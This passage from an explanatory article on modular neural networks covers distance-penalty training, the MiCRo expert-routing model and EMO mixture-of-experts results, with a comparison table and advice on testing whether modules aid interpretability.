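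L = L_task + λ(d₁|w₁| + d₂|w₂| + …),

where w is a weight, d is the length of its connection and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full version also penalises biases.) A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 2 therefore costs as much as a weight of 1 over a distance of 1. From time to time, the algorithm also swaps the positions of two units in the same layer if this shortens their connections. The swap does not change what the network computes.

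In one test, the network had to calculate two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two unconnected parts. In another, it had to calculate the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In one layer, all the information passed through a single active unit, whose activity closely followed the squared distance. Someone who did not know the formula could have used that unit to work out an important step in it. This is a gain in interpretability, though the researchers judged it by looking at the networks and knew the answers in advance.

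The tradeoff was higher error on the formulas, by about 28% in one case and almost elevenfold in another, although the errors remained small. Most of these networks took only minutes to train on an ordinary processor, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues applied the same method to recurrent networks that learned several related tasks. Such networks often develop groups of units with similar functions, but the units in a group are not normally more strongly connected to each other or closer together. With the penalty on distance, functional and structural modules developed together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds ways to extract the modules and identify their functions.

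MiCRo has hard modularity. AlKhamissi and colleagues made it by copying each transformer block of an existing language model four times and adding a router that sends every token to one copy. They trained it in three stages:

1. They trained the four experts on 3,055 examples of step-by-step reasoning, in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to an expert.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
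3. They trained the whole model on about 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, with no expert labels.

The experts largely kept their roles through the last stage. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two sets of math problems, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. People can also see from the router which expert handled each token. Across 1,000 short sentences, the router's use of the social expert correlated at 0.7 with human ratings of how much a sentence concerned mental states. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark, so it seems to do work that all the tasks need.

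The router's record shows which expert processed a token but not how the expert computed its output. The designers also chose the four categories, so a model with other divisions might have been just as easy to interpret. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that the brain-like categories are useful because they persist through further training, but the researchers did not compare them with an arbitrary division into four.

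MiCRo was at least as accurate as a model with the same architecture whose experts were not trained to specialise. Its advantage was clearer when the original model had 1 billion parameters than when it had 3 billion, the largest size tested. But MiCRo needs more memory than the original model, because it stores four copies of every block even though each token uses only one.

EMO, the mixture-of-experts model from Wang and colleagues, uses a softer method that needs no labels. One worked example was enough to choose a useful set of experts for a subject. The table compares the performance of EMO and the methods for smaller networks with that of ordinary training.

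| Method | Test | Ordinary training | Modular training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusterability penalty, no pruning | Small images of digits | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Clusterability penalty, with pruning | Small images of digits | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Brain-inspired modular training | Images of digits | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| EMO, all experts | Questions on many subjects | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| EMO, all experts | Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
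| EMO, all experts | Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |

EMO also allows a partial test of whether developers can train one module separately. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent* reports that the researchers retrained 32 of the 128 experts and put them back into the model. The complete model improved but still performed worse than the 32 experts alone. So built-in modules seem to make separate training possible, although the other experts still interfere with the result.

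The researchers have also suggested that an app for children could switch off the experts that respond to gambling or adult content. This would work only if the remaining experts could not handle those subjects, and EMO's main results do not show that. They show that a few experts are enough to handle a subject. To test the filter, researchers would have to remove the gambling experts and then try hard to get the model to discuss gambling, including by retraining it.

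### What each expectation implies in practice

Researchers who expect dedicated regions should use localizers to find candidates, then test them on tasks that could prove the label wrong. Before removing a supposed arithmetic module, for instance, they could list other abilities that should survive, including some that also involve numbers. After finding one part that matters, they should keep it switched off and search again. For a safety claim, they should also check whether the ability returns after a little retraining.

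Researchers who expect distributed codes should start with a particular behaviour and trace the computation behind it through the whole model. To change that behaviour, they should compare edits in many places and choose the most effective, even if another method locates the information elsewhere. They also have less reason to rely on removing a component as a safeguard, and more reason to monitor whole layers and test what the model does.

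If modules are directions in activation space, researchers should compare groups of units with subspaces on the same tasks, and limit how much the search for subspaces can distort the activation space. They should also test each candidate module both by deleting its activity and by replacing it with activity copied from a different input.

Developers who can afford to train their own model can build modules into it. They should compare the result with an equally large model trained without pressure toward modularity, and check that each module keeps its role after later training. It would also be worth giving both models to people who did not build them and asking them to predict what will happen when a part is removed. If the modular design helps interpretability, their predictions should be more accurate for the modular model.
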